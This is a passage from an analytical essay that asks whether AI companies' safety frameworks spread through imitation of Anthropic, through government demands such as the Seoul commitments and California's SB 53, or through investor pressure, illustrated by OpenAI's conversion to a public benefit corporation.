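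But OpenAI may not have taken any of this directly from Anthropic. In its framework, OpenAI recognises other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies", Anthropic's name for them, but links to the ARC Evals post instead of Anthropic's policy. ARC Evals had advised Anthropic and tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before release, so OpenAI could have learned the vocabulary from ARC Evals.

Other features seem to be the same idea under a new name. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, a commentary, describes Google DeepMind's capability levels as its parallel to Anthropic's safety levels and OpenAI's risk scores, though it also notes "a substantial philosophical contrast" between them. Anthropic gives the whole model one level, while the other two companies judge each ability separately. The contrast is smaller in practice, because a model that is dangerous only in biology would still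 reach Anthropic's level 3, and OpenAI's limits also apply as soon as one risk area reaches the relevant score.

OpenAI also scores each risk twice, before and after safeguards. Anthropic doesn't use such scores, but it does something similar. It sets a model's level by its underlying abilities, ignoring any safety training, and then has experts attack the version with safeguards before release. A company that borrows a rival's structure has some reason to rename the parts, so different labels aren't good evidence of independent work.

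The testing schedules are a harder case. Anthropic set its warning tests to trigger a sixfold rise in effective compute before the danger level. Suppose a model trained with 100 units of effective compute falls just short of the warning level. The danger level is then at about 600 units, and Anthropic would test again at 400, in time to stop. Google DeepMind planned to use the same sixfold buffer but to test only at every sixfold rise, so its next test would come at 600, leaving little or no margin. OpenAI would test by the time the model reached 200.

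Google DeepMind's testing interval is the same number as Anthropic's buffer, and both companies also test every three months. Google DeepMind might have borrowed these figures, but three months is a business quarter, so the companies could have chosen it independently. OpenAI's schedule was stricter than Anthropic's, and SaferAI's *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* praised it for that. A company that copied only to look respectable would have had little reason to make the schedule stricter, so OpenAI's choice fits a race to the top better than simple imitation. Google DeepMind's looser schedule doesn't fit either explanation very well.

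The three companies differ most on who makes decisions. Anthropic reported test results to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and needed board approval to change the policy. OpenAI left decisions to the chief executive, advised by a new Safety Advisory Group that the chief executive's team appointed, and gave the board the right to overrule those decisions. Google DeepMind did not name anyone to make decisions.

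The promises to stop also vary. Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet its own safety rules. OpenAI set two fixed limits but also described a pause as a last resort. Google DeepMind kept the option of continuing with "additional protocols", such as more precise tests, as long as these prevented models from reaching a dangerous level without safeguards. One critique is titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. If these companies were copying one another, they copied the method of risk assessment much more closely than the rules that would limit their own executives.

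The risk areas also changed in ways that imitation doesn't explain. In 2023 OpenAI was the only one of the three to list persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs on a large scale. METR's table shows that by the end of 2025 OpenAI no longer tracked persuasion, while Google DeepMind had added "harmful manipulation". But Google DeepMind did move closer to the other labs by extending its biological category to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

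### Borrowed wording in other frameworks

Google DeepMind is open about its sources. Its launch post, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), says the framework builds on the company's own research into dangerous capabilities and "follows the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling". A footnote in the framework cites four sources for that approach: a British government paper, the METR post, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework. The company also thanks METR for its expertise.

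Google DeepMind publicly acknowledges here that it drew on its competitors' work, which companies don't often do, but it doesn't say which of the four sources mattered most. Version 3.0 still cites METR, Anthropic and OpenAI, and version 3.1 links to Anthropic's page of policy updates and its plan for complying with the Californian law.

Among the passages METR reproduces from later companies' frameworks, Microsoft's show the most striking similarities to OpenAI's. Microsoft uses OpenAI's four levels: low, medium, high and critical. Under OpenAI's 2023 definition, a medium-risk model helps "existing experts" create a "known CBRN threat" (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear). In Microsoft's version, it helps an "existing expert" develop a "known CBRN threat". At the critical level, both companies describe an expert who uses the model to "develop a highly dangerous novel threat".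 Microsoft must have worked from OpenAI's text or from something very close to it. But Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest investors and sells its models, so this was hardly imitation between unconnected rivals.

Amazon is a better test because it has invested heavily in Anthropic. It calls its limits "Critical Capability Thresholds", which is closer to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" than to Anthropic's "safety levels", so it did not simply adopt its business partner's language. Amazon competes with Google in cloud computing, which makes pressure from a partner an unlikely explanation. Amazon's staff probably read Google DeepMind's framework, or a text based on it, and liked the phrase.

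Magic, a small company that builds coding models, seems to have used Anthropic's policy as a starting point. Anthropic's 2023 list of dangers begins "Our current understanding suggests at least two general sources of catastrophic risk", and Magic's begins "Our current understanding suggests at least four threat models of concern". The risks themselves would not lead two companies to open their lists with the same six words, and neither would METR's general post about such policies, unless it also contained the phrase. However, one sentence doesn't show where the rest of Magic's policy came from, and unlike most companies, Magic relies heavily on numerical benchmarks.

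The evidence for the other companies is weaker. Meta has moderate, high and critical thresholds, and promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical one and Meta can't reduce the risk. That resembles OpenAI's scheme. But Meta sets its thresholds differently, by starting from particular catastrophes and asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to cause them. xAI and Naver both organise their risks around misuse and loss of control. Anthropic divided risks similarly in 2023, into misuse and autonomy, but these are ordinary terms in AI safety research, so the similarity is little evidence of copying.

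METR's catalogue compares elements and doesn't measure how much text the frameworks share. A better test would run all twelve documents through plagiarism-detection software, along with a set of unrelated corporate policies for comparison, since those share stock phrases too. The examples here come from looking for matches, so they show that some companies probably borrowed some wording, but not how much of each framework is borrowed.

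### Bioweapon filters

Anthropic claims to have influenced other companies' safeguards as well as their documents. Its main example is the classifier, an automated filter that checks users' requests and the model's answers and blocks dangerous material. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its level 3 safeguards, which use classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says some other companies have since put in place bioweapon-related classifiers "in a similar vein".

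If those companies were copying, they were copying more than wording. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have become so good at blocking these requests without something much like its policy, because the work involved so many parts of the company. Engineers had to build the filters into live products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that partners selling Anthropic's models ran the same filters. A rival would not take on this much work merely to look respectable, and Karnofsky himself isn't certain that the result was worth the effort.

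But Anthropic doesn't name the companies or offer evidence of why they acted, and OpenAI, at least, had its own reason. Under its 2023 framework, it could not release a model with a high biological risk until safeguards reduced that risk to medium. According to METR's March 2025 catalogue, published two months before Anthropic turned on its new safeguards, OpenAI had already found that versions of one of its systems without safeguards were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI was therefore approaching its own limit at about the same time and would have needed some protection of this kind even if Anthropic had done nothing.

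Filters were also an obvious choice. Anthropic was already using a classifier to catch harmful prompts in 2023, well before it had a model at level 3. Copying may still have played a part earlier. If OpenAI took the idea of a biological threshold from Anthropic in 2023, both companies would have built similar filters in 2025 just by following their own rules.

### Did OpenAI start first?

The most serious objection to the copying account is that OpenAI may have begun its framework before Anthropic published its own. In that case, the three-month gap would mainly show that OpenAI took longer to finish.

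The October announcement gives this some support. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, published 37 days after Anthropic's policy, introduced a team led by Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It named four kinds of risk for the team to track: persuasion, cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves and adapt. These are close to the four in the final framework. OpenAI linked the work to promises it had made with other labs in July 2023 and to an upcoming British summit on AI safety, but did not mention Anthropic's policy. A large company could have done all this in five weeks, but it would have had to move fast.

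Madry's career is weaker evidence. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that, according to his LinkedIn profile, he had joined OpenAI full-time about six months before the announcement. He would therefore have been there well before September, but he may have spent those months on something else.

Other details suggest that the work had not got far. OpenAI called the team "new" and was still recruiting for it. It described the policy in the future tense and under a different name, the Risk-Informed Development Policy. The passages that most resemble Anthropic's, on containment and deployment, appeared only in December. The document was still unfinished then. OpenAI labelled its sample tests as illustrative and left placeholders for the results.

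It is quite possible that OpenAI would have published some kind of framework in late 2023 or 2024 without Anthropic, given OpenAI's earlier promises and the summit. An internal draft from before 19 September 2023 would be strong evidence for this. But it would not explain the shared wording in the final text, which suggests influence from Anthropic or from the testers who had advised Anthropic. Anthropic's policy probably affected what OpenAI wrote, and perhaps how soon, but the evidence that it caused OpenAI to write a framework at all is much weaker.

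By May 2024, Google DeepMind had two rivals' frameworks to read, and it said that it had used them. The timing of its own framework may owe more to governments than to its rivals. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* noted that the company planned to discuss the framework at the Seoul summit the following week.

Anthropic was the first to publish a safety framework, but the general design came at least partly from people outside the company. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic described its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano were developing, and of government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. It also thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. The outside contributors were also in contact with OpenAI and later advised Google DeepMind, so some of what looks like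 labs copying Anthropic may be several labs taking the same advice.

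## The case for government pressure: summits, laws and compliance documents

Governments also asked AI companies for safety frameworks. Between July 2023 and December 2025, officials and legislators made six sets of demands on developers, starting with voluntary promises and ending with state laws. All six, including the voluntary ones, count as coercive pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's sense. If this pressure made the frameworks common, most companies would have published one even if they had never seen Anthropic's.

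### From voluntary promises to law

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the agreed text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), they promised to have experts attack their models before major releases, to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on what their models could do. They intended the promises to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

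In the eight commitments, the companies agreed to test for biological, chemical and radiological risks, for cyberattack abilities, and for models that could copy themselves. They did not commit to writing a safety framework, but Anthropic's policy two months later and OpenAI's framework in December covered much the same risks. Because both companies had already signed the same list, the overlap between their documents is weak evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic. The list doesn't show that the government chose the risks either, since the companies probably helped to write it.

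The British government came closer to asking for a framework. In September 2023, its Technology Secretary asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the request covered nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling", or managing risk as models become more capable. The government announced the replies on 27 October in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. A written answer in the UK Parliament lists the companies that replied, the same seven that had made promises to the White House.

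This is close to the hypothetical case of Alder, Birch and Cedar and the minister's letter. OpenAI announced its own framework project on 26 October, a day before the replies came out. It had received a government's question about capability scaling in the same month that Anthropic published its policy, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered more. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft received the same request and could read the same policy, but neither was enough to get them to publish a full framework before 2025.

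In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments obtained a much more specific promise at their summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. Under AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. The agreement set no penalty for breaking these promises, but it did set a deadline and publicly name the companies that had signed.

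The next demand came from the European Union, which published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign, but the AI Act binds them either way. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show it by different means. Before they put a model on the European market, signatories must write a framework that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The framework must also include risk tiers based on measurable abilities, with at least one tier that no current model has reached.

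California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million. A developer is large if its annual revenue is at least $500 million, and a model is frontier if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly identical text but allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

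### Publication dates and the Paris deadline

If companies published because governments asked, their frameworks should appear around the governments' deadlines. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that over half of the companies with frameworks had announced theirs in 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) gives exact dates for every public version up to July 2026. The table lists the first versions alongside the Seoul promise. The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

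| Company | First framework | Made the Seoul promise | Revised its framework by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | May 2024 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | May 2024 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | May 2024 | Yes |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | May 2024 | Yes |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | February 2025 | No |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | May 2024 | Yes |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | May 2024 | No |
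| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | May 2024 | Yes |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | May 2024 | No |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | May 2024 | Yes |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | May 2024 | No |
| Nvidia | 17 February 2025 | February 2025 | No |

Nine companies published their first framework in the 272 days between the Seoul promise and 17 February 2025, seven of them in the last fifteen days. Google DeepMind also released the second version of its framework in the same fifteen days, on 4 February.

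Imitation can't easily explain this rush. Meta published its framework on 3 February and Microsoft published its own five days later, which is hardly long enough to read a rival's framework, write one and get it approved. Anthropic's policy had been public for more than sixteen months, so both companies could have copied it earlier, but the Paris deadline gave them a reason to publish in early February.

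The deadline explains the timing of the documents better than their content. Microsoft's definitions closely match OpenAI's, although the Seoul text didn't require that. A company that has to produce an unfamiliar document by a fixed date has an obvious reason to start from someone else's. Imitation may also have affected who signed, because a company would have looked careless for staying off a list that included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

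Five of the twelve companies fit the government account less well. Anthropic and OpenAI published before any government had asked for a framework with thresholds. Google DeepMind published four days before Seoul, though it knew the summit was coming. Nvidia signed on 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, and published ten days later, so it had probably started writing before it signed.

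Magic is the clearest exception. It published its policy in July 2024, seven months before it made the Seoul promise, and its list of dangers begins with almost the same words as Anthropic's. Among the twelve, it is the best evidence that a company could adopt the idea without first promising a government anything. But Magic could also have seen the Seoul text, and it may have expected to join later.

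By July 2026, four of the seven companies that published frameworks in the February rush had not revised them, although models had become far more capable. One would expect this from companies that wanted to meet a deadline and had little further use for the document.

Zhu's dates also weaken one piece of evidence for convergence. In December 2025, METR counted five more common elements in the later frameworks than it had in March, but three of the five were in Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks. Neither company had changed its text, so METR must have read the same words differently.

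### Separate documents for the law

The new laws have led companies to write a second kind of document. Anthropic issued the first version of its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate text. xAI instead reissued its existing framework on 30 December under a new name, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

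Part of Anthropic's compliance document comes almost directly from the statute. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update, and Zhu says this passage tracks the law "almost verbatim".

OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presented as an account of how its practices align with "emerging legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). The company said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The new document serves as OpenAI's official framework under Californian law and as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. One OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in California, and another, in Ireland, is responsible for compliance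 in Europe.

The law's effect is especially clear in the differences between OpenAI's two documents, because the same company wrote both. The Preparedness Framework sets the threshold for catastrophe at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The compliance document uses the much lower threshold in SB 53, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

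Harmful manipulation is an even clearer example. A year after dropping persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in the compliance document. It called its approach "exploratory" and said that monitoring after release may suit many of these risks better than testing beforehand. It set tiers for the other three kinds of risk but not for manipulation. As far as one can tell from the text, OpenAI had not changed its mind about the danger and added the category because the EU Code requires it.

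OpenAI also promises to publish a changelog, with justifications for material updates, within thirty days. OpenAI and Anthropic took this rule from the same statute, but someone who compared their documents without knowing the law would probably conclude that OpenAI had copied Anthropic.

OpenAI may still have borrowed the idea of keeping two documents from Anthropic, which did it first. No law requires two, and xAI has only one. But lawyers at both companies could have come up with the idea independently. California can fine a developer for failing to follow its published framework, so a company has good reason to limit that framework to what the law requires and put more ambitious or experimental promises elsewhere. OpenAI says it keeps a separate Preparedness Framework because that document covers practices that go beyond the law and may define catastrophic risk differently.

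Legal pressure has been more effective at getting labs to adopt frameworks than at shaping the details. xAI revised its framework again in June 2026, and Zhu counted 44 material changes but found no published explanation of them. By then SB 53 required a justification for any "material modification". The law doesn't define that term, so xAI may have judged that none of its changes required one.

### How a voluntary policy became law for rivals

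Much of what governments asked for was already in the labs' voluntary policies. Anthropic and Karnofsky had hoped those policies would shape later laws, and the laws do look much like them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators while they were debating the main state bills. All nine call on developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a version of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks.

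The bills that became law required roughly what the leading companies already did. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53 without those provisions. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, and New York's legislators dropped a similar rule from the RAISE Act. Companies don't always get what they want, however. Illinois legislators kept such a rule in their bill, SB 315.

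Influence therefore passed from companies to governments and back to companies. Anthropic published a policy in 2023. The Seoul text called for something similar from sixteen companies, and CSIS thinks officials probably negotiated that text with them in the weeks before the summit. Most of the companies complied. By the time California's legislators passed SB 53, they could describe a framework as normal industry practice and require one from any large developer that still lacked it. xAI now has to maintain a kind of document that Anthropic introduced voluntarily, regardless of what anyone at xAI thinks of Anthropic's policy.

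This makes it harder to choose between copying and government pressure as explanations. One lab's policy may have changed its rivals' behaviour through summits and legislatures as well as through rivals reading it. If a campaigner persuades one lab to adopt a new safeguard, every large developer might eventually adopt it. But SB 53 came two years after Anthropic's policy, and legislators left out several rules that companies disliked.

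It is uncertain how much credit Anthropic can take for this. CSIS prefers to describe the process as "coevolution", in which governments, companies and outside experts developed the same ideas at the same time, often with the same people involved. The 10²⁶ threshold that most of the state bills use comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, not from any lab's framework. By September 2025, most of the frameworks that California's legislators could point to had been published around a deadline set by another government, so the industry practice they were writing into law was partly the work of governments.

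### Companies that published nothing

Twenty companies had signed the Seoul promise by February 2025, including all twelve publishers. Zhang and colleagues count the other eight as having broken it: 01.ai, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu. Even without IBM and Samsung, whose documents METR left off its list, at least six companies made the same promise as Meta and Amazon and didn't keep it.

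The Future of Life Institute records the status of several of these companies as of June 2026. The table compares them with Meta and xAI, which did publish, and with two Chinese companies that never signed.

| Company | Home country | Seoul promise | EU Code | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | United States | Signed | Declined to sign | Yes |
| xAI | United States | Signed | Signed the safety chapter only | Yes |
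| Mistral | France | Signed | Signed | No |
| Z.ai | China | Signed | No public position | No |
| DeepSeek | China | Did not sign | No public position | No |
| Alibaba | China | Did not sign | No public position | No |

Mistral is the hardest of these cases to explain by government pressure. It is based in the European Union, which regulates frontier models more broadly than any American state, and it signed both texts. Meta refused to sign the EU Code but still published a framework and updated it in April 2026.

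Mistral may have had a legal way to avoid publishing a framework. Signatories to the Code have to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and OpenAI treats a summary as enough for the public. Mistral could have filed a framework that outsiders haven't seen. It could also argue that the Seoul promise didn't apply, because the text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But Cohere, G42 and Naver could have made the same argument, and they still published their frameworks. The institute's reviewers offer another explanation, that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

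These companies faced few consequences for breaking the Seoul promise. When a member of the British Parliament asked in July 2025 how the government would make signatories honour it, a minister replied that the government expected them to stand by their agreements and that its AI Security Institute was in discussions with major developers. The minister mentioned no deadline or penalty in the reply, which is published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This kind of pressure works on companies that care about their reputation with the government, but others can easily ignore it.

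A company's home country doesn't fully explain who complied. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both based in Abu Dhabi and signed the Seoul commitments, but only G42 published a safety framework.

The three Chinese companies are easier to explain, because their government had different requirements. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required developers of public chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks to test for. According to Zhang and colleagues, these rules mainly concern content, discrimination, fair dealing and security, and none requires a company to publish thresholds for catastrophic risk. A February 2024 draft of the standard did include an instruction to pay attention to models that could copy themselves, write malware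 or help make biological or chemical weapons.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also pledged through a state-backed domestic industry alliance to test models before release and throughout their use. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities without publishing the results. So a company without a published framework may still test its models and face government pressure.

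The case of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai counts against the idea that a good example is enough. All three could read Anthropic's policy, and from July 2025 they also had a Chinese model to follow. That month the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, which they meant as an example for other developers. A year later, none of the three companies had published a framework of its own. Political distance from American labs can't explain why they didn't follow one from Shanghai.

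Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators make a safety framework a condition of registration. The three companies have had access to other developers' frameworks for years. If regulators adopt the recommendation and the companies publish their own frameworks within a few months, the government's demand will be a much better explanation than imitation.

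## The case for investor pressure: ownership forms

No law requires a frontier lab to take a particular legal form, so government pressure can't easily explain why several labs became public benefit corporations. Investors are a more likely influence, because frontier labs need a great deal of their money, and a company's legal form affects how much they can earn and what its directors owe them. If investors and cloud companies won't fund the forms they dislike, the surviving labs will have similar forms even if none copied another. DiMaggio and Powell predicted something like this for any field that draws its resources from a few similar sources.

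### Why investors might have the last word

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made the general argument in July 2024, though about safety frameworks rather than ownership. Gallagher summarises their reasoning in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Training a frontier model can cost billions of dollars, and the investors and computing companies that pay for it won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a lab that starts out caring about safety has to act like any other profit-seeking company to keep getting money and computers. Hermle and Leicht concluded that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

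This argument leads to the testable prediction that investors will get rid of any ownership form that limits what they can earn. They would tolerate a form that only allows directors to consider goals other than profit, as long as the directors rarely act on those goals.

### How a public benefit corporation works

Delaware has let companies register as public benefit corporations since 2013, and Anthropic and OpenAI both use this form. Directors of an ordinary company generally have to pursue its shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance those interests against the interests of the people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its founding documents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public, states its public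 benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain how a benefit corporation differs from an ordinary one. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the company, they would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing his offer, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. The directors of a benefit corporation could have considered the public's interest as well.

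But directors decide for themselves how much weight to give each interest. A court will accept their decision if they were well informed, had no personal stake in it, and didn't do something no sensible person would approve. One lab's board could release a risky model because the company needs the revenue while another's holds back a similar model, and both would probably be acting legally.

Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance, and only if they own enough shares. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares between them. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it became a benefit corporation, so anyone suing alone would have needed a stake of about $10 billion. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. At the price Anthropic set for its shares in November 2026, $2 million comes to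 about 24,100 shares. Users and members of the public can't sue under this law, even though they might be the victims of a catastrophe.

Shareholders in a public benefit corporation keep most of their usual powers. They elect the directors, vote on a sale of the company, and can vote to turn it back into an ordinary corporation, which has taken only a simple majority since 2020. The company must report to them on its public benefit every two years but doesn't have to publish the report. Ortutay notes that shareholders generally don't prefer the form, because it gives the board more power. But they can still vote the board out, so directors who put safety ahead of profit are secure only while shareholders tolerate them. A lab that wants firmer protection has to add something else, such as a nonprofit parent or a special class of shares.

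### OpenAI's path from nonprofit to benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. It says it raised $137 million in cash donations, along with free or discounted computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google (OpenAI, 2024). By 2019 it thought it would need around $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence, far more than donors would give.

OpenAI therefore set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors and employees could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The company raised a little over $100 million at first and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

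Five years later, OpenAI needed much more money, and investors began to attach conditions. In October 2024, it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024), investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't change to a for-profit structure within two years. They received convertible notes, a kind of loan that can later become shares. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI secures $6.6 billion in funding from Microsoft, Nvidia* reports that the notes would convert only if OpenAI became a for-profit company and removed the limits on investors' returns.

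In December 2024, OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The corporation would run OpenAI's business, while the nonprofit would own some of the corporation's shares and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

The next condition put even more money at stake. On 31 March 2025, the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI, part of it from other investors. Under the terms in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would get $10 billion in April. It would get up to $30 billion more in December if it had reorganised its finances by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. Otherwise it would get only $10 billion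 more, so missing the deadline could have cost it $20 billion.

SoftBank's condition was that OpenAI carry out a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall", meaning a change to the rules for who gets paid out of OpenAI's profits, in what order and up to what limit. SoftBank mainly wanted normal shares in a company that could pay unlimited returns. In its announcement, it didn't ask for a benefit corporation or for the nonprofit to give up control.

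OpenAI also had to negotiate its restructuring with Microsoft, its largest investor and main supplier of computing power. The talks took nearly a year, and Fortune (2025) called them the main obstacle to the restructuring. A separate Fortune (2025) article reported that Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the new company, worth around $135 billion, and access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with such services.

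OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. *Built to benefit everyone*, by its board chair, Taylor (2025), put the nonprofit's stake at roughly 26%, worth about $130 billion, and said the nonprofit would receive more if the company reached a certain valuation. Employees and other investors held 47%.

### What the attorneys general added

The nonprofit would probably have lost control of OpenAI if investors had been the only people with power over the company. But OpenAI's assets belonged to a charity, so two state officials could object. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

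Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, a week after OpenAI announced the $6.6 billion round. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, then changed the plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

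The attorneys general then negotiated the details. The nonprofit alone appoints the new company's directors. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This goes well beyond the balancing that Delaware law requires. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits, and the committee's chair can't sit on the company's board.

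OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) adds some protections against later changes. OpenAI needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the company's stated mission, sell it, or, with a few exceptions, create new shares that can vote on directors. The nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to weaker rights for itself. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, whereas Delaware law would have let it report privately every two years.

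Critics think OpenAI still gave up too much. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, pointed out in 2025 that the old company had a contractual duty to put its mission above everything else, and that benefit corporation directors have no such duty by default. The final terms restore the duty for safety and security but not for the rest of the business. In a later update, the campaign noted that the nonprofit is not the only body that can remove directors. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

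Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued over its shift towards profit. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), so the new structure stayed in place.

Investors still funded OpenAI under these conditions. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) records that SoftBank paid the rest of its own commitment on 26 December 2025, which brought its stake to about 11%. When SoftBank signed the deal in March, OpenAI was still planning to end nonprofit control, so SoftBank probably expected OpenAI's directors to have more freedom to favour shareholders than they ended up with.

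### What other labs chose

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021. It can't have copied the form from OpenAI, which was then a capped-profit company, and it chose the form before it had the investors it depends on today. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and president, has said that the form gives the company more legal protection from shareholders if it doesn't maximise profit. The form also let Anthropic tell investors and employees from the start that the public benefit would come first if it conflicted with profit. That overstates the law, which only requires directors to balance the two.

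Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. OpenAI wasn't a benefit corporation at the time, although The Decoder described xAI's registration as mirroring OpenAI and Anthropic. Nevada's reporting rules for benefit corporations are also stricter than Delaware's. According to The Decoder, xAI had to have an outsider assess its social and environmental impact every year and publish a report.

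xAI kept that status only until May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites state records and CNBC. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time. xAI announced a $6 billion funding round later that month, so investors may have wanted the change, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did. Musk may just have wanted to avoid the reports. xAI is now called SpaceXAI and belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

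Two newer labs with founders from OpenAI chose different corporate forms. Safe Superintelligence is an ordinary for-profit company, although its founders say its whole purpose is safety. Thinking Machines Lab is a public benefit corporation.

| Lab | Form | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
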